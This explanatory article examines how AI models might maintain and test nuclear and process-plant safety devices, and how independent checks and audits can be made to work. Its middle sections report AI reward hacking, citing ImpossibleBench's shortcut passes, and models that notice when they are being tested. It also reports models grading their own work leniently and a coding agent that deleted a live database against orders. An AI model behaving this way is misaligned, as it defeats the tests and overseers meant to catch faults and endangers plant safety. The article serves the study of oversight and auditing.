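People tend to check less carefully when they expect an earlier crew to have done its job, which can make a series of checks much less reliable. If each of four checkers independently missed one mistake in 100, all four would miss only one in 100 million. Under the high level of dependence in THERP, a method for estimating human error, each later checker has about an even chance of repeating the previous checker's miss, so all four would miss about one mistake in 800.

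The Air Force relieved four senior officers of their commands and withdrew a bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also banned units from storing nuclear and non-nuclear weapons in the same structure and required signs on the non-nuclear ones. Separate storage is the better remedy because it prevents a hurried crew from picking up the wrong missile even if nobody reads the signs.

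Another change went against the usual separation of duties. In January 2008 the Air Force wanted one person at each base to be both the officer accountable for munitions and the weapons custodian, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Combining the jobs makes it clear who is responsible and prevents two people from each assuming that the other has kept count, but it also removes a chance for one person to notice another's error.

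According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force created a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles in response to the flight and the discovery that the military had mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan in 2006. The warheads' physical safety devices, which did not depend on anyone knowing the warheads were there, remained in place throughout the flight despite all the missed checks.

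### Rules on AI

No public US rule appears to address the use of AI to maintain the safety devices of nuclear weapons. Neither the 2024 instruction nor the Air Force directive of January 2026 mentions AI. Public commitments instead concern decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions to begin or end their use.

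General rules still restrict what an AI model could do. Under the Air Force's software manual, programs that need an independent check must not be able to modify themselves, and checkers must be able to read and audit the source code easily. New programs must normally be written in Ada, C or C++. It would be hard for a large neural network to meet the audit requirement even if its supporting code were in C, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. A model also could not serve on a two-person team, because the rules require certified individuals.

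The rules are less clear about tasks that affect the weapon only indirectly. A model that could wrongly pass a faulty safety device would normally need an independent evaluation. A model that only proposed test dates, drafted repair instructions or summarised inspection records might not need one, though a poor schedule can also leave a fault undetected.

The Air Force Safety Center began rewriting the software manual in 2025. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 experts met for three days to work on it and that the center planned to publish the new version later that year. Segura lists emerging technology and cyber requirements among the reasons for the rewrite but does not mention AI.

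## What changes when an AI model does the maintenance?

An AI model can do maintenance work that no fixed self-test can, such as reading twenty years of work orders, judging whether a valve is wearing out and writing the repair plan. But it learns its abilities from data, so engineers can't list in advance what it will miss, and a second model that checks it may miss the same things. In 2026, AI models at US nuclear plants mostly search documents and help people prepare work. Companies have begun testing models that act on their own in process plants, but these models run the process and don't maintain its safety devices.

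### What AI does in plants today

Most of the 94 US reactors have adopted some form of AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), is available to the whole fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the Californian company Atomic Canyon built NIVA with three industry organisations. One of them is NEI, the trade association that wrote the method for changing test intervals.

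NIVA launched in August with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One answers questions using regulatory guides and technical reports, and the other finds past events that resemble a current problem. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes a planned third assistant that is closer to maintenance, a troubleshooting module that will help plan the response to degraded components. Austin's schedule put the module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August its pilot was still months away.

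Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle reactors, already uses AI to prepare maintenance. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes an agent, introduced in June 2025, that searches past experience to help staff troubleshoot equipment and put together work packages, the instructions technicians take into the plant. Another agent helps planners include the right safety information. Burkett is a communications manager at the company, and the article gives no error rates.

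IEEE Spectrum stressed that NIVA and a rival product report to people and stay away from plant operations. That is reassuring about direct control, but technicians follow work packages when they work on real equipment. If a model drafts the test procedure for a pressure sensor and leaves out the step that reopens the isolation valve, a technician who follows the draft will leave the sensor cut off from the vessel. The maintenance records from Olkiluoto showed that people already make this mistake, and a good assistant could reduce such errors by flagging missing steps.

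Other models predict failures. At Limerick, the plant with the new digital protection system, AI tools found miscalibrated sensors before they caused expensive power reductions, according to *Nuclear’s comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, a page by the consultancy Verdantix. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes teams using AI as they review component inspection data during a shutdown. In the oil and gas industry, the vendor SLB promotes AI tools that continuously monitor instrumented safety barriers on its page *Safety Barrier Management*.

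One way to find a drifting sensor is to train a model to predict its reading from other measurements, such as flow and temperature. This can catch a fault that a comparison of identical sensors would miss, such as the software bug that made all three of the vessel's pressure sensors read 72 bar instead of 80. If someone retrained the model on data from after the bug, it would no longer catch the fault, because it would learn to predict the faulty reading.

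The clearest example of AI that can act for an operator is a live trial in June at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, announced in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Honeywell's agents detect abnormal situations in the process and can respond to them. The announcement comes from the vendor and concerns running the plant, not testing its safety devices. The agents in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* do less. They look for anomalies before the ordinary alarms sound and help staff resolve them. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports on a project to automate reactor control, but not maintenance, at US national laboratories.

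These tools differ in how an error could reach the vessel's shut-off valve or sensors.

| What the model does | Example on the vessel | How an error does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finds documents and drafts work | Writes the procedure for testing a sensor | A technician follows a procedure with a missing step |
| Predicts failures and proposes dates | Moves the valve's test from June to December | A seized valve stays in service for six more months |
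| Acts | Bypasses a sensor | The sensor is off before anyone has looked at the decision |

An agent that keeps the process steady can make the vessel safer without touching the valve, by reducing pressure surges. Suppose the pressure surges once in ten years and the valve's probability of failure on demand is 0.009. An unprotected surge then happens about 0.0009 times a year. If the agent cuts surges to one in 50 years, the figure drops to 0.00018. But suppose the agent also maintains the sensors, and one in 20 of the remaining surges is caused by an error that also disables the protection. Those surges alone happen 0.001 times a year, so the vessel is less safe than it was without the agent. This is the old argument for separating control from protection, and it applies to a shared model as much as to a shared computer.

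### Behaviour learned from data

Engineers can go through a fixed self-test line by line. Westinghouse could match each failure of its protection equipment to a watchdog timer or a checksum because someone had written each test for a known purpose. Nobody can do that for a large learned model, so engineers have to estimate its diagnostic coverage from trials, and the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

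A trial can look careful and still produce a misleading score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a model that looked for security flaws in code. It scored 68% on a widely used benchmark, but only about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. A model that predicts valve failures could get a similarly inflated score if its trial included valves from its training data, or near copies of their records.

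A model that sets test dates affects the data it will later learn from. Suppose it rates one make of valve as very reliable and stops scheduling tests for it. Hidden failures in those valves then go undetected. When engineers retrain the model, the records show no failures for that make, and the model's confidence in its rating increases. A fixed yearly test avoids this problem because it produces a result for every valve, regardless of how reliable the valve is expected to be.

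Replacing scheduled tests with a model's predictions can greatly reduce protection, even if the model is good. Suppose the model predicts 80% of the dangerous failures of the valve in the earlier PFD examples, and the plant tests the valve only when the model predicts a failure. Over 15 years the PFD would be about 0.026, three times what it would be with a yearly test and no model. Keeping the yearly test and adding the model would lower the PFD to about 0.002.

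Model updates are another difference. A checksum routine behaves the same way until an engineer changes it, but a plant that rents its model from a supplier may get a new version several times a year. Each version could have different blind spots, and the plant would have to repeat its trials to find them.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Most of the evidence on how models behave when they have to pass tests comes from coding. An agent writes a program, runs the tests, fixes what fails and stops when everything passes. Sion and April point out that the tests work as a reward. Many wrong programs would also pass, because any set of tests checks only a small part of what a program can do, and nothing in the loop favours the correct program over the wrong ones that pass.

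They measure this with an "evaluation gap":

gap = share of programs that pass the visible tests − share that pass hidden tests of the same specification

A plant could calculate something similar. If 99% of valves pass the tests that a model schedules and runs, but 93% pass when an outsider picks the time, the gap is six percentage points. The gap might be unintentional, caused by something like the valve exercise that always came ten minutes before the official test.

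Some models exploit tests more directly. In 2025 Zhong and colleagues published ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass means the agent took a shortcut. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. When the researchers hid the tests, such passes almost disappeared. SpecBench, another benchmark that Sion and April cite, found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grows with program size.

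Sion and April's own experiment found no gap, as the model's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests in all 15 runs. The specifications were precise and the programs were small, which probably left the model little reason to take a shortcut. In the impossible tasks, by contrast, a shortcut is the only way to pass. Maintenance can come close to that situation. If a plant has to restart at 6 a.m. and the valve is too slow, passing the test conflicts with the test's purpose, and a model scored on restarting the plant on time is under the same pressure as a shift manager.

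Recent models also often detect when they are being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence about an AI maintainer than about a checksum, which works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### Models that share their mistakes

One model could schedule the valve's test, write the procedure, interpret the result and summarise it for the manager. If it wrongly treats a partial stroke as a sufficient test for this type of valve, it will schedule partial strokes, leave the leak test out of the procedure, record the test as complete and report that the valve is in good order. All four documents will be consistent, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

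Using a different model helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four choices, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

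Two newer studies that Ghanem describes looked at programs instead of quiz answers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents use 23 models to write 48 versions of the missile-interceptor program from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Taking the majority output of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a threefold reduction, compared with about 19-fold for the student programs in the 1986 experiment. The two experiments may not be closely comparable, since a few very bad programs can dominate such an average. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

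Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. Ghanem cites an experiment in which models graded texts and gave their own output higher marks than human graders did. The effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Other researchers found that a model acting as judge also favours models similar to it, so having a similar model do the review does not fully remove the bias.

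Ghanem's paper offers a way to calculate what shared mistakes cost. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error on a given job, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from job to job. The chance that an error gets past both, averaged over all jobs, is

chance of escape = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same jobs are hard for both. Suppose one model writes test procedures, another checks them, and 10% of the procedures are for unusual valves.

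| | Familiar valves | Unusual valves | All valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of procedures | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| The writer makes an error | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| The checker misses an error | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| An error gets past both | 0.05% | 12% | 1.2% |

Multiplying the two averages, 2.9% and 10.5%, would predict that 0.3% of procedures go out with an error. The true figure is 1.2%, four times as high, and nearly all the procedures with errors are for unusual valves.

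Ghanem calls this factor of four the coincident-failure ratio. A plant can estimate it by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted by someone else. In the example, the checker misses 43% of the writer's own errors and 10.5% of errors planted evenly across the procedures. A ratio of one would mean that the writer and checker fail independently. A checker can do well on planted errors and still be a poor check on a particular writer, so Ghanem treats independence as a property of the pair. Two companies with separate managers and budgets could meet the usual definition of independence and still rent the same model.

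No one has yet measured this ratio for models that build, defend and test the same system, and Ghanem presents that part of the argument as a hypothesis. The evidence about pairs of models makes the hypothesis likely, though the size of the effect could vary a lot between kinds of work.

### Checks that don't depend on a model

Ghanem does not conclude that a person must check everything. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems with no human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task. People also make the same mistakes as each other, because they share training and textbooks. A good check depends on the checker having different blind spots from the model that did the work, and a person's probably differ more than another model's do.

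A person can lose that advantage quickly. Someone who reads the model's answer before forming their own tends to adopt its assumptions, much like the nurses who heard the dose before checking it. Ghanem recommends that reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the model's answer.

Where possible, Ghanem prefers deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule and give the same answer every time. For maintenance documents, a short conventional program could reject:

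- a schedule that leaves any valve untested for more than a year
- a procedure that closes an isolation valve and never reopens it
- a request to bypass one sensor while another is out of service

None of these rules depends on a language model's judgment of what is normal, so the model's blind spots don't weaken them. However, they don't cover every case. The program can enforce a maximum interval of one year, but it can't determine whether a year is too long for a valve in salty air, so someone responsible for the vessel has to decide that.

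For work too quick for human approval, Ghanem suggests that an accountable person approve a set of actions in advance. The actions should be reversible, and the model should be unable to go outside the set. On the vessel, the set might include a partial stroke at night but not a change to the trip limit. Instructions alone are not enough. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit order to make no changes. The company recovered the data from a stored copy, and the agent's supplier then separated the agent's working area from live data.

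### From programs to valves

Ghanem, and Sion and April, wrote about software, and some of their advice is harder to apply to physical devices. Testing a program doesn't change it, so a checker can run a thousand hidden tests in a row. But if a valve that has stood still for three months sticks and then comes free during a test, that test has removed the evidence of the fault, and a repeat will show a healthy valve. Sion and April want the checker to hand back a failure that the builder can reproduce, which may be impossible here. The checker would have to provide a recording of the valve's position during the first test instead.

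Evidence about a valve also goes out of date, because a valve corrodes whether or not anyone touches it. Last year's test results for a program still apply if nobody has changed the program or its surroundings.

Measuring the coincident-failure ratio on the devices themselves would be slow because real failures are rare, and planting faults in working safety valves would be expensive and risky. But much of what an AI maintainer produces is text, such as procedures, schedules and summaries of test results. The plant's operators could insert errors into copies of these as cheaply as into software.

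In one respect, physical devices are easier to check than programs. Sion and April found that between 0.7% and 2.3% of their checkers' tests were wrong, mostly because the specification left some behaviour open. A shut-off valve has a much shorter specification. The valve must close within 4 seconds and hold the pressure, and both can be measured with a stopwatch and a gauge, without relying on a model. These measurements can't show whether 4 seconds is fast enough, so checking the valve will not reveal a wrong limit.

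Sion and April's rule about incentives applies almost unchanged to AI maintenance. They warn that a checker rewarded for a clean result has the same incentive as the builder. If a plant scores both its maintenance model and its checking model on hours of production, both will be biased toward production, even though they are separate systems. Their reporting rule is also useful. The checker should list what it did not verify instead of giving one overall score. For the vessel, the checker might report that the valve moved in 2 seconds, that nobody tested it for leaks, and that the result came from a quiet day with no surge.

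### How people lose the skill to check

Plans for AI maintenance usually include a person who can take over if the model fails. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a better automated checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its people in practice, which could leave that person unable to do the job.

If an automated checker finds 80 of 100 errors, a skilled reviewer who finds half of the rest adds 10. If the checker finds 98, the same reviewer adds one. Keeping the reviewer in practice costs the same in both cases but brings a tenth of the benefit in the second, so a manager who watches costs will cut it. If the checker then breaks down, the plant will need a reviewer who can find errors alone after it has stopped paying to keep one in practice.

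Gan and Gan worked out an example in which an organisation chooses how much practice to pay for, weighing its cost against the cost of missed errors.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the better checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice. It starts retraining people as soon as the checker fails, and within ten periods the difference between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points. But the errors that people missed in the meantime may already be in the plant.

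The organisation with the better checker still finds more errors on average if the checker rarely fails. If the checker is out of action 5% of the time and detection stays at its lowest level throughout each outage, the organisation finds about 95% of errors, compared with 86% for the one with the weaker checker. It finds a smaller share if errors cluster in the outages, for instance when one software update breaks the checker and also corrupts the trip limits.

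Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum level of skill instead of letting costs determine it. In their example, keeping enough skill to find at least half of the errors during any outage raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. The others already keep that much skill, so their costs don't change. Reviewers can also become more suspicious during an outage. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, detection at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, but they also carry out many needless investigations.

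Retraining takes time, so it can't replace a reserve of skill. Suppose people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. Ability falls three times between the first period and the fourth, so to have an ability of 1 in the fourth, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

All of these figures come from a model with assumed costs and rates of forgetting. The closest real evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals. Before the hospitals introduced an AI aid, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study was observational, so the drop may reflect changes in the patients or the doctors' effort as well as in the doctors' skill.

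Some professions already require practice. Licensed reactor operators in the US must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Neither rule requires maintenance technicians to practise judging a valve without a model's help. A plant could arrange that practice by running some tests without AI or by using simulated faults.

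People can also check badly while the model is working. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a usually reliable system's suggestions. Shah recommends giving reviewers a manageable workload and the evidence behind each of the model's warnings. More practice would not help reviewers who know how to find errors but don't have time to look for them.

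### What the rules say

In June 2023, the NRC began examining whether its rules were adequate for AI. The NRC says its October 2024 report, which covered the regulations and more than 500 guides, found the framework "generally sufficient". The agency now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The term comes from Executive Order 14434, and the NRC says it refers to the same technologies.

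The report nevertheless found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, two of which bear directly on maintenance. The first, "implied manual actions", covers guides that assume a person will do a task. For example, a guide might tell the plant to inspect a valve and note anything unusual, without considering what that means if a model looks at a photograph. The second covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists the report's recommendations, which include new guidance on data quality, systematic testing and fail-safe design. At the same workshop, companies asked for "sandboxes" where they and the NRC could jointly try out AI in safety-related work.

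In early 2025 the NRC data scientist Matt Dennis still described the regulations as flexible enough to adapt to AI (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). By September a working group had compared nine ways to fill the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred several kinds of guidance, including a desk guide for staff and a general regulatory guide on AI. It considered new regulations, reliance on industry standards and making no changes less desirable. The group recommended starting with specific uses such as online monitoring, and acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. In December 2026 the NRC still described work on specific applications as a future task.

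The NRC's guidance on self-tests would already limit an AI model at a nuclear plant. A large language model seems unlikely to match the quality of the protection system it tests, so a designer would probably have to rely on the exception for test software that is well separated from the protection system.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses learning machines more directly. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a press when it recognises a hand. The manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying such a component. It is arguable whether the wording covers a model that a company trains once and never changes. The regulation also gives little guidance on a model that only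 decides when someone should test the camera.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and that those people have suitable competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how they should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

The strongest caution about AI that repairs things comes from international standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for safety integrity levels 2 to 4, so a designer who uses it has to justify the choice. That edition came out long before today's models. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It discusses how to use AI in safety functions and how to use conventional safety functions to protect a process that AI controls, but it sets no requirements. A follow-up specification,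 ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

The technical report has a category for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A model that proposes test dates for the vessel's valve would probably belong there. It never sends the valve a command, but if it delays a test, a seized valve could stay in service.

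## How can an outsider audit a system that keeps its own records?

An outsider needs evidence beyond the records the maintainer writes. Suppose the logic unit on the pressure vessel logs 52 weekly valve tests, all passes, and an auditor checks that every entry is present, dated and complete. This confirms that the log is complete, but not that the valve works. If the unit records its command to the valve as the test result, the log would show the same 52 passes even if the valve had seized.

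An auditor can measure something the maintainer doesn't control, repeat some of the tests, and arrange for records that nobody can alter unnoticed. The auditor can also plant known faults to see how many the maintainer's own checks find. These methods help little if the auditor has a reason to report good news, so it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

### Evidence from outside the log

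The easiest outside evidence to get is often a measurement that someone already makes for another purpose. The pipeline company, for example, meters the gas it delivers to the vessel for billing. If the valve closed fully at 1:00 on Sunday, the meter should show the flow stopping at 1:00. The logic unit can't change the billing meter, and an auditor could check a year of recorded full closures against its readings in an afternoon. However, a partial stroke may barely affect the flow, and the meter won't register a very small leak.

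Repeating tests costs more but can check almost anything. Suppose a company has 1,000 valves, all logged as sound, and an auditor tests 59 of them chosen at random. If 5% of the valves are faulty, the chance that all 59 are sound is about 0.95⁵⁹, or 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty valve. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of valves, so 59 would also be enough for 100,000. The auditor has to draw the sample and keep it secret, for the same reason that an outsider should choose the dates of surprise tests.

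An auditor should repeat a logged test soon after the original. A valve with 2 dangerous failures per million hours has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in the ten days after a test, so a failed repeat casts doubt on a logged pass. A successful repeat is weaker evidence that the log is accurate, because the first test may have freed a valve that was sticking.

Digests make a log tamper-evident. A digest is a short code computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. Each log entry includes the digest of the entry before it, and someone outside the plant stores the newest digest every day. If a valve took 6 seconds to close and someone later changes the 6 to a 3, every digest from that entry onward changes, and the last one no longer matches the outside copy. Storing the digests costs very little, but they can't show whether an entry was true when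 the logic unit wrote it.

A stronger method, called attestation, uses a secure area of the processor to sign a statement identifying the exact program that produced a record. This makes it much harder for the plant or the vendor to fabricate records with a different program. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) warn in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that attestation proves which program ran, but not that it behaved correctly. If the pipe to a pressure sensor is blocked, an attested reading still gives only the pressure of the gas trapped by the blockage.

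A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the data. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. The digests were correct, but only for the part the software had read. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. A valve's test record, for example, might state that the stroke stopped at 20% and that nobody tested for leaks.

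### Seeded faults

Seeded faults test the checker instead of the log. The checker may be a technician, a self-test or an AI model, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Someone outside the maintainer lists the kinds of fault that matter, such as a closed isolation valve, a drifting sensor or a wrong trip limit.
2. That person decides how many faults to plant and how many misses to allow, and writes this down before starting.
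3. They mix the faults in with sound devices, without telling the checker which are which.
4. The checker works as usual, and the auditor compares its findings with the list.
5. Someone removes every planted fault and confirms that it is gone.

A fault planted as a test becomes a real fault if someone forgets to remove it. Planting one in a working safety device also amounts to bypassing the device and needs the same permission as a bypass. Most test faults should therefore be planted in spare devices, on test benches or in copies of records.

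If a checker finds a share d of such faults, and its chances on each one are independent, the chance that it finds all n seeds is dⁿ. A checker that finds 90% has a chance of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, of finding 29 out of 29. A perfect score on 29 seeds therefore supports the claim that the checker finds at least 90% of such faults, with 95% confidence, because a worse checker would get that score less than one time in 20. In general, the number of seeds needed with no misses is

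n = ln(0.05) / ln(d), rounded up

If the checker misses one or two, the same claim needs more seeds.

| Share of such faults found, at 95% confidence | Seeds with no misses | Seeds with one miss | Seeds with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Raising the standard from 90% to 99% takes about ten times as many seeds, and so about ten times the work if each seed takes the same effort. Even a checker that finds 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires finding all 29 seeds. With 61 seeds and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 41%.

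The auditor has to fix the numbers in advance because they may be tempted to extend a failed test. Suppose a checker misses one of 29 seeds, so the auditor plants another 17 to reach the 46 in the table. A checker that finds only 90% of faults then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from under 5% to about 7%.

All these figures are valid only if the seeds resemble real faults. Finding 29 closed isolation valves doesn't show that a technician would find software that distorts readings above 85 bar. Twenty-nine copies of one fault are also closer to one seed than to 29, because a checker that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, since earlier checks tend to remove the easy ones. An auditor can reduce this problem by copying faults from the plant's own history, especially those that people found by accident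 after the tests missed them.

The sound devices matter too, because a checker that reports a fault in every device will find every seeded fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. By the same arithmetic, 59 sound devices without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

Auditors can be tested too. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose testing people who evaluate AI systems much as forensic laboratories test their staff. Where possible, simulated cases would be hidden among real ones so that evaluators couldn't take special care with the simulated ones.

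### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two inspections of the same equipment can give an estimate of how many faults both missed, without anyone planting faults. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose Ana inspects a plant and finds 20 faults. Ben inspects it without seeing her list and finds 15, of which 12 are also on hers. Ben found 12 of Ana's 20, or 60%. If he found 60% of all the faults, his 15 imply a total of 25. Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two remain. As a formula:

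estimated total = (Ana's faults × Ben's faults) / faults they both found

If they had only 6 faults in common, the estimated total would be 50. Together they would have found 29, leaving about 21 undiscovered, so a small overlap suggests that many faults remain.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With an overlap of 10 instead of 12, the estimated number of remaining faults rises from two to five. Nobody may repair the faults Ana finds before Ben arrives, or he can't find them again. In a real plant, people will also sometimes disagree about whether two reports describe the same fault.

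The method can badly underestimate the number of faults if the same ones are hard for both inspectors to find. Suppose a plant has 50 easy faults, of which each inspector finds 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each inspector finds 50 faults, and 41 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Between them they have found 59, so they would conclude that about two remain, when the true number is 41.

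Two copies of an AI model would probably tend to miss the same faults, and so might two technicians with the same training. In that case, the estimate of the total number of faults is best read as a minimum. Two different methods, such as a person with a gauge and a program that reads the logs, are less likely to miss the same faults. But if each method is suited to different faults, the two may find too few of the same ones, which would make the estimate too high.

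### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

An auditor who finds a fault still has to report it. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and traditionally they hired the auditors themselves. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and send the results to the state's regulator.

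*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tried another arrangement. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups of nearly equal size and followed them for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
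| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Re-checks | None announced to auditors | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earn between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings match the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors charged less, on average, than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples, so some had probably not taken them all.

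Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the drop probably wasn't just because the new system attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

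Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

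The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and call both figures tentative.

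Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, the research centre behind the work, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015. Many plants now also have instruments that send live emissions readings. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment throughout India and bar auditors from auditing their own work. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so they do not themselves guarantee the separate payment used in the experiment.

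### When the vendor sells the audit

A company that sells a self-maintaining protection system might also sell a yearly audit of it. This conflict is worse than the one in Gujarat because a bad report could cost the vendor sales of the whole product, while an honest auditor in Gujarat risked losing one client. The Gujarat remedy would be for someone other than the vendor to assign an outside auditor, pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and repeat perhaps one in five of the auditor's measurements. The repeat measurements would need to be taken on the device, because rereading the log would not show whether its entries are accurate.

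Randomly assigning auditors helps less when they share software. If five audit firms all rent the vendor's AI model, they will have much the same blind spots, whichever one is chosen. The re-checks should therefore use different tools as well as different people.

Penalties also have to reach someone who can respond to them. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because their managers wanted to avoid penalties. Fining the owner of a logic unit won't change the fixed program it follows, but the owner can demand that the vendor correct the program. If the system learns from a score, audit results could be part of that score, though the system might then learn to do well in audits rather than to keep the valve working.

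The plant may not hold the evidence an auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to get data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. A plant that buys a self-maintaining system should write its auditor's right of access into the contract before it pays.

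### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's account of the case, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had such software.

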